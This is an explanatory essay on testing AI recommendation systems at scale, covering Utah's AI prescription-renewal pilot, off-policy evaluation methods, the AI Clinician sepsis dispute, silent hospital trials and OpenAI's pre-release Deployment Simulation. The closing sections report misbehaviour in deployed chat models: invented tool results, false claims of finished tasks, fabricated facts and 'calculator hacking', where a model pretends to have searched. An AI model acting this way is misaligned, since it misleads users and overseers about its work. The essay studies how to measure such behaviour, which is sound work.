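# Testing AI Recommendations at Scale When the Risks Cannot Be Fully Calculated

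## Why a large trial is already a deployment

AI systems now propose drug doses, driving routes, prices and answers to questions, and people or other machines act on many of these proposals. The developer, the buyer or sometimes a regulator normally tests such a system before it goes into wide use. A test on a few thousand cases will catch most frequent failures, but it will probably miss a harm that affects one person in 50,000. It also cannot directly show a harm that arises only when many people follow the same advice at once, as when a navigation app sends every driver in a city down the same side street. Detecting either kind of harm takes a much larger trial with real patients or drivers, and a trial of that size is hard to distinguish from deploying the system.

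Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, live since January 2026, is also a deployment because patients take the drugs that the AI renews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the state as the first to "safely evaluate autonomous AI" for renewing the prescriptions of people with chronic conditions, and describes a programme in which an AI system may legally take part in medical decisions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database, then either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the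 output for the first 250 patients.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These early figures look good, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and their agreement doesn't measure how many patients were harmed. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would appear, on average, once in every forty phases of 250 patients. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by four companies, with two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, signed on.

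### A hospital group and its numbers

A hypothetical hospital group makes 1,000,000 dosing decisions a year, each for a different patient. Under current practice, the dose seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, or 100 a year. A company offers the group an AI system that reads the patient's record and proposes a dose. On a few thousand past cases, the system's doses were closer than the staff's to what specialists judged right, so the system looks better on average.

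That average can improve even as more patients are seriously harmed. Suppose the system spares 1 patient in 100 a day of nausea but raises the rate of serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Among a million patients in a year, 10,000 are spared a day of nausea and an additional 200 suffer serious harm, yet the average dose is still closer to the specialists' choice. Serious harm is so rare that it barely changes an average taken over all patients.

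A *recommendation* is an action, such as "give 5 milligrams", that an AI system proposes and that a person or another system may follow. The rule behind it is a *policy*, which maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Engineers may train a policy on data, or people may write it down. The hospital group's current practice is also a policy, the *baseline policy*. The group knows its results from experience, which is a great advantage over any new policy.

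*Exposure* is the number of cases in which a recommendation can affect the world. If the system runs in the background and nobody sees its output, exposure is zero. A recommendation that a doctor reads and rejects still counts, because it could have changed the dose. The *harm rate* is the share of cases in which a defined harm occurs, so somebody has to decide beforehand what to count. *Severity* is how bad one instance of the harm is. A harm rate means little unless the reader knows which harm it refers to, because nausea and permanent kidney damage might occur at the same rate but differ enormously in severity.

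The *upper bound* is the highest harm rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95%. If a test of 3,000 decisions shows no serious harm, the upper bound is still about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the group would seriously harm 1,000 patients a year, ten times the present number. Andy Stirling, who studies scientific advice to governments, warned in *Nature* in 2010 against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is none.

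### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty describes part of this difficulty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which people do not know the distribution, usually because no group of similar instances exists and the situation is "in a high degree unique".

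This definition depends on whether similar cases can be grouped. The hospital group's current practice is a risk in Knight's sense because its staff have made a million similar decisions a year for many years. The new system is harder to classify because all of its million decisions would share any hidden flaw it has. Whether such a flaw exists is a single question, and last year's million decisions by human staff provide little evidence about it.

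Knight did not think the line was perfectly sharp. He observed that practically all real-life decisions rest on opinions, which people turn into rough odds and act on. Risk scientists today recommend doing this openly. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an assessor who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. The assessor should also state what knowledge the range is based on and how strong that knowledge is. Anyone can always name a range, so in that sense no risk is truly incalculable. But the range records what the assessors believe, and if they believe it on thin evidence, the actual harm may fall outside it.

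### What "larger than we can calculate" can mean

People who call a danger incalculable may have any of three different situations in mind. One is a very large loss with a known probability. Suppose the hospital group's drug database fails once in fifty years, judging by the records of many similar hospitals, and each failure seriously harms 500 patients. The average is then 10 patients a year. Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, writes this case as R = p·C, probability times consequence. Insurers use a slightly more detailed version, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) set out in *Dark Speculation*. In it, the total loss over a period is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the random number of events and each Z is the random loss from one of them. This kind of risk can be calculated, and people who call it incalculable mean something closer to "unbearable",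 because the database harms nobody in a typical year and then, in one year, harms 500 patients on top of the usual 100.

Other losses can be listed, but their probability is unknown. For example, a software update could make the dosing system confuse micrograms with milligrams in every hospital of the group on the same morning. The group could estimate the size of the loss, say 2,000 patients seriously harmed before somebody switches the system off, but no such system has run long enough for anyone to work out how often this happens. If experts put the chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 a year, the expected harm ranges from 2 patients a year to 100, which is as much as all the serious harm the group causes now.

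Carpenter and colleagues take as their model an exercise of this type that the United States government sets for insurers. The government describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the coordinates, the amount of caesium-137 and the wind direction, and asks each insurer to estimate its likely losses. Insurers can do that, but they cannot work out from their claims records how often such bombs go off in Atlanta.

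There can also be losses that nobody listed. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on a century of environmental and health disasters, calls this "ignorance", as distinct from both risk and uncertainty. Its clearest example is the chemicals known as CFCs. They were fairly inert under normal conditions and by conventional measures less hazardous than the substances they replaced, so they too looked better on average. Until researchers proposed a mechanism in 1974, hardly anyone had thought a hole in the ozone layer possible, let alone estimated its likelihood.

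Engineers have been surprised in the same way by systems they had studied very closely. *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994) recounts that the major American reactor safety study of 1974 did not consider that burning cable insulation could start a serious accident. The next year, a worker using a candle to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. After candles were added to the list of possible causes, simulation tests of electrical safety systems found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

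The hospital group cannot give an example of an unlisted harm, because writing it down would list it. Carpenter and colleagues build this into their mathematics. They sort catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have already happened, and they treat writing scenarios as a way to move events out of the first group. They also argue that unimagined harms are a much bigger problem for the most advanced general-purpose AI than for medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how much harm it does, so the open question is mostly how often the drug causes it. A dosing system probably falls somewhere between the two. An overdose causes the same injuries whoever chose the dose, and most of the possible injuries are already in textbooks. How a system might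 cause them, and how many patients it might affect before anyone notices, are much less familiar.

A *calculable risk* is a harm that somebody has listed and whose probability and size we can bound with data or argument. The database failure is one, and the confusion of units might become one after enough testing. An *unforeseen harm* is a kind of harm that nobody listed before the trial, so nobody set up a way to measure it.

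### The argument in three premises

The case for treating a large trial as a deployment can now be put in a few lines.

1. Some consequences of advice appear only when many people follow it.
2. A trial large enough to show those consequences exposes people to them.
3. Before the trial, nobody can bound the size of those consequences.

Therefore the trial risks harm that nobody has bounded.

There is decent evidence that some consequences appear only at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. This shows that the tests in use missed something, but not quite that only scale could have revealed it, since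 a better small test might have done so. That leaves room for an objection to the premise, because old records may already contain the rare events, engineers can replay stored cases through the new system, and statisticians can extrapolate from moderate numbers to large ones.

Krohn and Weyer argue that society forgives failed laboratory experiments on the condition that they have practically no effect outside the laboratory. The experimenter must be able to reverse or interrupt the operation, or its effects must be negligible. A hospital group can interrupt a dosing trial on half a million patients at any time, but it cannot reverse overdoses already given, and half a million patients is not a negligible number.

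In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) argues the converse, that any introduction of a new technology is in fact a social experiment, because surprises remain likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. He also cites David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology's social effects are unclear while it is young and easy to change, and by the time they are clear it may be too entrenched to change. His solution, which is also the objection to the premise about exposure, is to introduce the system in stages, watch what happens, and keep each step small and reversible, so that the harm becomes apparent while few people face it.

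The remaining claim is that nobody can bound the harm in advance. Krohn and Weyer quote a 1965 internal memorandum in which Clifford Beck, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, denied that there was any objective way to calculate the probability of accidents, even in principle. Every such calculation assumes the conditions under which accidents happen, and no calculation can show that the analyst assumed the right ones. The European Environment Agency draws a similar lesson from its cases, calling it a "virtual certainty" that some factors lie outside any risk assessment. The objection to this claim is that some bounds don't depend on prediction. A trial limited to 10,000 dosing decisions cannot directly harm more than 10,000 patients, even if something goes wrong that nobody foresaw.

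Harm that nobody has bounded may still turn out to be small, or may never occur. The conclusion also doesn't settle whether the hospital group should refuse the trial, which is a further question of ethics and law. Refusing could also lead to harm, which the group can calculate quite well. Under current practice, 100 patients are seriously harmed every year. If the new system would have halved that rate, refusing it would mean that 50 of those patients are harmed needlessly each year.

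## Estimating results from past records

The hospital group can begin with its records of past dosing decisions, which go back years, instead of with new patients. In many of those decisions, the doctor happened to give the dose that the new system would have recommended. *Off-policy evaluation* means using records made under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. Exposure is zero because these patients have already been treated.

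For each past decision, the group needs the situation (what the doctor knew about the patient), the action (the dose), the probability that the baseline policy would choose that action in that situation, and the outcome. The records contain only the outcome of the action taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the example of internet advertising, where the advertiser learns whether a user clicked on the adverts shown, but not whether the user would have clicked on others. Software that chooses adverts partly at random can log the exact probability of each choice. Doctors keep no such log, so a statistician has to estimate the probability from how often they gave that dose to similar patients.

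### Weighting the records

Suppose the records cover 1,000 patients, each of whom had a 0.2 probability of getting the high dose. Of the 200 who got it, 12 came to harm. To estimate the harm rate of a policy that always gives the high dose, *inverse propensity weighting* lets each of those 200 patients stand for 1/0.2 = 5 patients:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · mᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of records, yᵢ is 1 if patient i came to harm and 0 otherwise, mᵢ is 1 if the doctor's action matches the new policy's and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability of the action the doctor took. The result is 12 × 5 / 1,000 = 6%.

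Dividing 12 by 200 gives the same answer, but the weights matter when doctors treat different patients differently. Suppose that half the patients were severely ill and had a 0.3 probability of getting the high dose, that the other half had a probability of 0.1, and that all 12 harmed patients were severely ill. The raw rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%, but the weighted estimate is 12 / 0.3 / 1,000 = 4%. The weighted estimate is the right one, because severely ill patients make up three quarters of those who got the high dose but only half of all patients.

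An upper bound needs a margin for chance. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that depends only on the number of records n, the largest possible weight b, and the accepted probability of error δ, here 0.05: b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). In the simple case with weights of 5, the margin is 5 × √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 19 percentage points, so the upper bound is about 25%. This is very loose compared with the bound of just under 10% that the group would get if it treated the 200 high-dose patients as an ordinary random sample.

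Inequalities that also use the observed variance give much tighter bounds when harm is rare. Suppose the group uses a full year of records covering 1,000,000 decisions, the doctors gave the recommended dose with probability 0.2, and 20 of the 200,000 patients who got it suffered serious harm. The estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. Hoeffding's upper bound is 62 in 10,000, but Maurer and Pontil's "empirical Bernstein" inequality gives about 2 in 10,000, which is low enough to rule out the earlier hypothetical system's serious harm rate of 3 in 10,000. So in favourable conditions the group can detect a rare harm from old records, without a large trial.

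### When doctors rarely gave the recommended dose

Past records are often poorly suited to this method. Suppose doctors gave the recommended dose with probability 0.001. Among 1,000 patients, about one received it, and that single record has a weight of 1,000. The estimated harm rate is 0% if that patient stayed well and 100% if not. Hoeffding's margin is now about 3,900 percentage points, which is useless for a rate that cannot exceed 100%. The method therefore requires *overlap*, meaning that in every situation the baseline policy must have had a reasonable probability of taking the action that the new policy would take. Overlap may be poor when a system's main selling point is that it recommends what doctors seldom do.

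If nobody ever gave the recommended dose to a certain kind of patient, the formula adds zero harm for those patients, as though they had all stayed well. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that such gaps can only lower the expected estimate. A lower bound on benefit is therefore safe, but an upper bound on harm can be much too low. The group can avoid this error by counting patients who stay well instead of patients who come to harm. Untried doses then add no successes, and one minus the lower bound on success is a valid upper bound on harm, although it will be close to 100% if many doses are untried.

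### Adding a model of outcomes

Statisticians can also skip the weights, train a model to predict each patient's chance of harm at the recommended dose, and average the predictions. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. Its estimates vary less from sample to sample, and it can produce them even for doses nobody tried. But estimates for those doses are extrapolations, and any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

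The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) · Σ [ qᵢ + mᵢ · (yᵢ − qᵢ) / pᵢ ]

where qᵢ is the predicted chance of harm for patient i under the new policy. Suppose the model predicts 3% for everybody, when the truth is 6%. It then expects 6 harmed patients among the 200, but there were 12. The 6 extra cases, each with a weight of 5, add 6 × 5 / 1,000 = 3 percentage points, and the estimate is 6% after all. Now suppose that the model is right, but the statistician wrongly believes that doctors gave the high dose with probability 0.1. Weighting alone would give 12%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 6%, because the model expects exactly the 12 cases that occurred and there is nothing to correct. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 9%.

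This is why only one of the two models has to be right. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the two errors, so an error of 3 percentage points in predicted harm and an error of a tenth in the probabilities leave a bias of about 0.3 points. But the models use the same patient chart, and if it omits something that influenced both the dose and the outcome, both models will usually be wrong. The estimator also does not fix poor overlap. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) notes that the estimator's variance can still be quite high when the weights are large, and proposes shrinking them, which adds some bias.

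### Guarantees before use

Many policies make a sequence of decisions for each case, and the weights for those decisions are multiplied together, so the combined weight can become very large. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh showed the effect on a simplified version of "mountain car", a standard exercise in which software must drive a weak car up a hill. In 100,000 recorded runs of up to 20 steps, the average weighted score was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest theoretically possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on that theoretical maximum, so its 95% lower bound was about minus 5.8 million for a score that can only lie between 0 and 1.

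They solve this by capping every weighted score at a threshold. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. They used a twentieth of the records to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound, which came to 0.154. They then tested the method on adverts, using a simulator built from the data of a large company's website. The new policy's true rate was 0.086 clicks per visitor, against 0.0765 for the old one. They needed 2 million records to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many, but few hospitals have that many records for a single treatment.

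A bound of this kind is valid only if the engineers chose the policy without looking at the records used to calculate the bound. If they try thousands of policies on the same records and keep the best, they will tend to pick one that scored well by chance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) sets the same requirement for both weighting and doubly robust estimates.

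*Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, build this precaution into the training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. The hospital group might define g as the new policy's rate of serious harm minus the baseline's. The algorithm must then satisfy

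Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns when trained on it. To achieve this, the algorithm splits the data in two. It searches one part for a promising candidate and uses the other, held-out part for a safety test, which computes a high-confidence upper bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the group keeps its baseline policy.

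Thomas and colleagues tested this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom the policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. They defined undesirable behaviour as more low blood sugar than under the initial policy. A standard algorithm often produced policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

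The insulin algorithm was "quasi-Seldonian", meaning its guarantee relies on approximations such as the central limit theorem. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. Using approximations is reasonable for low blood sugar, which is common, but they are least reliable when the records contain only a handful of harmed patients. Thomas and colleagues also state that the framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

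### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to judge a medical policy from records concerns sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions. Every four hours it recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, they estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI's. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those recommended. However, Komorowski and colleagues said the system needed prospective trials.

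Their estimate used weighted importance sampling, a form of inverse propensity weighting that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had examined such estimates using its own sepsis policy. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal worked on both that paper and the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had received the policy's recommended treatment at every step. The average stay was 13 steps, and if doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time, they agree with it 13 times in a row in about 1% of cases.

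The 25 patients were also probably among the less ill, since they stayed for an average of only 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action had only 167 matching patients.

With so few matches, the ranking of policies depended on the estimator. A doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy. One without a model of outcomes ranked never treating anybody highest, because the only patients who match that policy are those who were well enough to need neither drug. Gottesman and colleagues also cast doubt on the argument from mortality. They plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended dose and found the lowest mortality where the gap was zero, as the AI Clinician's developers would expect. But they got similar curves when they replaced the recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often,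 so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to be right.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar oddity in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 models its developers built, giving no drugs scored higher than the treatment the doctors gave. Jeter and colleagues attribute this to how cases are weighted. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score. If the AI would have treated the patient very differently, the case gets almost no weight in the AI's score, so a policy can avoid a lower score by departing from the doctors' treatment in the hardest cases.

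They also rebuilt the system and found that their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weaker evidence against the original system because they did not have its code, used 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and worked in one-hour steps. Komorowski and colleagues responded with a second paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), which describes their methods in more detail.

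Researchers can check whether estimates of this kind are too optimistic by running the new policy in a simulator. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such an experiment with simulated sepsis patients. Both weighted importance sampling and a learned model of the disease gave high estimates for a policy that then performed poorly in the simulator. Researchers in this field still use past records, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) includes an estimate of the advice's value from a held-out group of patients.

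### What the chart leaves out

A *confounder* is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. A statistician can adjust for it only if it is in the records. A doctor might give a high dose because a patient looks grey, for example, and not note this in the chart. No statistical test on the records can rule out missing confounders like this one.

One response is to ask how wrong the probabilities could be. Suppose the records suggest that every patient had a 0.2 probability of getting the high dose, but doctors also acted on things they saw and didn't record, so the true probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. Each of the 12 harmed patients could then have a weight anywhere from 2.5 to 10, which puts the estimated harm rate between 3% and 12%, before any margin for chance. More records will shrink the margin for chance but not this range, because the range depends on an assumption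 about doctors.

Even a reassuring check for hidden confounders can miss a problem in the way researchers score outcomes. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for preventing further clots on data from 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. Weighting left an effective sample of only 0.21% of the patients, or about 94, so Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, in which a model estimates the value of following a given policy from each point on. The learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0069 on an outcome scale about 1.4 wide, and by 0.0101 after Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration. Chance would rarely produce the larger gain (p = 0.0002). Its "E-value", which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away, was a very reassuring 18.

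The gain nevertheless fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.291), when Rhee subtracted the outcome that each patient's initial condition predicted. The score was based on disability after three months, which depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. The E-value did not reveal this problem because severity was already in the records and affected the result through the score. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but the gain fell by three quarters. This result comes from one registry and one group of treatments, so other such gains may be real, but it shows that a very small p-value and a high E-value are not enough to justify a trial on half a million patients.

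### From old records to future cases

All these methods estimate how the new policy would have done in the past. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that a learned policy may not work well at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment change. They consider past records most reliable for refining existing practice, where overlap is good, and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

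Some recent work includes the shift in the guarantee itself. In *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules for how much stock a shop should order, and the system replays each rule on past demand. Replay avoids the problem of overlap because, to a good approximation, customers want the same goods whatever the shop has ordered, so engineers can calculate what any rule would have cost. A hospital cannot do this, since a patient who got 5 milligrams has no recorded response to 10. (Engineers can also replay old conversations through a new chatbot, but the user's next reply was a reply to the old one.)

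Huang and colleagues compare each new rule with a baseline rule that the shop's managers trust. They compute a lower confidence bound on the new rule's saving in replay, using a wider margin to account for the number of rules they try. A rule passes if this bound is at least ξ, the largest difference they allow for between average savings in replay and in use. For example, if a rule saves 40 dollars a week in replay with a margin of 15, the lower bound is 25, so the rule passes if ξ is 10 and fails if ξ is 30. If no rule passes, the shop keeps its baseline. As long as the actual difference is no larger than ξ, a rule that passes will, with high probability, cost no more on average than the baseline in the next period.

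The weak point is the choice of ξ. Huang and colleagues suggest ways of estimating it, including one based on how much replay and actual results differed in earlier periods. This method works for ordinary swings in demand, but if the coming period is unlike any in the records, ξ may be too small, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

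## Tests meant to have no outside effect

The hospital group has to run a system to learn whether it will work once engineers connect it to a hospital's computers, because an estimate from past records does not show this. The group can do so without exposing patients to the system's recommendations, as long as nobody receives the output. The test can use invented patients, stored cases or current inpatients.

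In a *simulation*, a program invents patients, takes the doses that the system under test recommends and calculates how each patient responds. Engineers can run it on as many invented patients as they like, and it can show the consequences of a dose that nobody has ever given. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reviews tests of clinical software on simulated care pathways. However, a simulation contains only what its programmers put in. If they forgot that grapefruit juice raises the level of some drugs in the blood, no number of runs will reveal an overdose from it.

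*Replay* means feeding stored cases to the new system. The cases are real, complete with misspelt notes and missing laboratory values, but they are over, so the patients' responses to any new dose are missing. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) describes a replay of 493 admissions to one hospital. The language model's choices of antibiotic matched prescribing standards that the researchers had fixed in advance more closely than the doctors' choices did, and the drugs cost slightly less. The researchers did not look at what happened to the patients, so they draw no conclusion about benefit or harm. (They call the study "shadow-mode", a term better kept for live cases.)

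In *shadow operation*, the system works on live cases, but nobody acts on its output. In a hospital, for example, it receives current patients' data through the hospital's own software, with the usual delays and gaps. The test therefore does not include any effects of the advice. A navigation app in shadow operation sends no drivers down a side street, so it causes no traffic jam there.

### Silent trials in hospitals

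Medical researchers call shadow operation a "silent trial". *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing in the intended clinical setting "without affecting patient care or institutional operations".

One such trial in Toronto found a fault that had made a promising model useless. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and estimates whether a blockage will need surgery. On past images, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen blocked kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unblocked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on images from current clinic visits and hid the results from the clinicians. On these 523 kidneys, the AUROC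 was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked, including the 387 that were not.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and had more of their blockages on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images, and the new images were PNG files. Converting them to JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. Because the team had used the first 523 kidneys to find the fault, a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys was a fairer test. In that trial, the retrained model reached an AUROC of 0.91. Replaying the original images could not have revealed the problem, because they were all JPEGs.

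Smaller losses seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* reports on 12 models that predict laboratory results and ran silently on live hospital data. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One likely reason is that some data that appeared available in the hospital's archive were not accessible when the models made their predictions. For instance, a blood result dated Monday may not reach the live record until Tuesday.

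Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They measured its performance by F1, which is high only if the system finds most of the real side effects and raises few false alarms. On past notes, the system scored 0.92 for current side effects. During three months of silent operation on 884 notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients, but part of it may come from the change of measure, because the silent scores also cover judgements about cause and certainty.

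These systems all predict or detect something, and the right answer becomes known whether or not anyone acts on their output. A dosing system is harder to judge because a patient's outcome reflects only the dose given. In about five weeks of shadow operation, the hospital group would collect 100,000 decisions. Suppose the system agrees with the doctor in 80,000 of them. Those patients' outcomes show how the recommended dose worked. The other 20,000 patients got a different dose, and any change in harm from adopting the system's doses would have to come from patients like them. The group can apply off-policy evaluation to these records, but the method requires overlap, as it did with the old records.

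Shadow operation is much better at revealing gross errors. If the system confuses micrograms with milligrams, the group will see doses a thousand times too high or too low on the first morning, and no patient will have received one. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) lists other things to measure in a silent phase, such as missing data, delays, performance in subgroups of patients, and how often the system is given a type of patient it was not built for. The paper leaves to later studies whether clinicians can use the system, when they override it, and whether they follow it when it is wrong. Gallifant and colleagues ran a separate randomised study of how 17 staff worked with their system.

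Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the scoping review, calls silent trials "a low-risk way to test technology" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. A small risk remains because if the system correctly warns of an overdose while its output is hidden, the patient still gets the overdose. The hospital group should therefore decide beforehand whether anyone may look at the output during the trial and step in.

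### Replaying ChatGPT's traffic before a release

OpenAI has used replay on a much larger scale to forecast how often a new version of ChatGPT will misbehave. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method that they call Deployment Simulation. Despite its name, it is mostly replay, because the conversations are real and only the next answer is new. It has five steps:

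1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of these answers to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
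5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four deployed models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, sexual material or help with violent crime, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task when it has not. The sample excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

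The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standing set of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the results showed neither an increase nor a decrease. When small changes are included, the lead narrows, with Deployment Simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

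The forecasts of actual rates were fairly close. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

However, Deployment Simulation failed to beat a crude forecast that assumes every rate stays where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which penalises a forecast for making the observed counts improbable, was slightly worse. A test of whether Deployment Simulation was better gave p = 0.66. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and the crude forecast is hard to improve on in those categories. Deployment Simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, though 11 categories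 from one release are weak evidence. These larger changes matter more for safety, because a forecast of no change can never warn of a bad release.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses before the release of GPT-5.4. They improved the method after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse. One error had put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7. Their openness about these changes makes the results more believable, but the changes mean that the final comparison with the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) no longer counts as a confirmatory test.

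### The largest miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers under the previous model to 1.7, but it more than tripled to 35.2.

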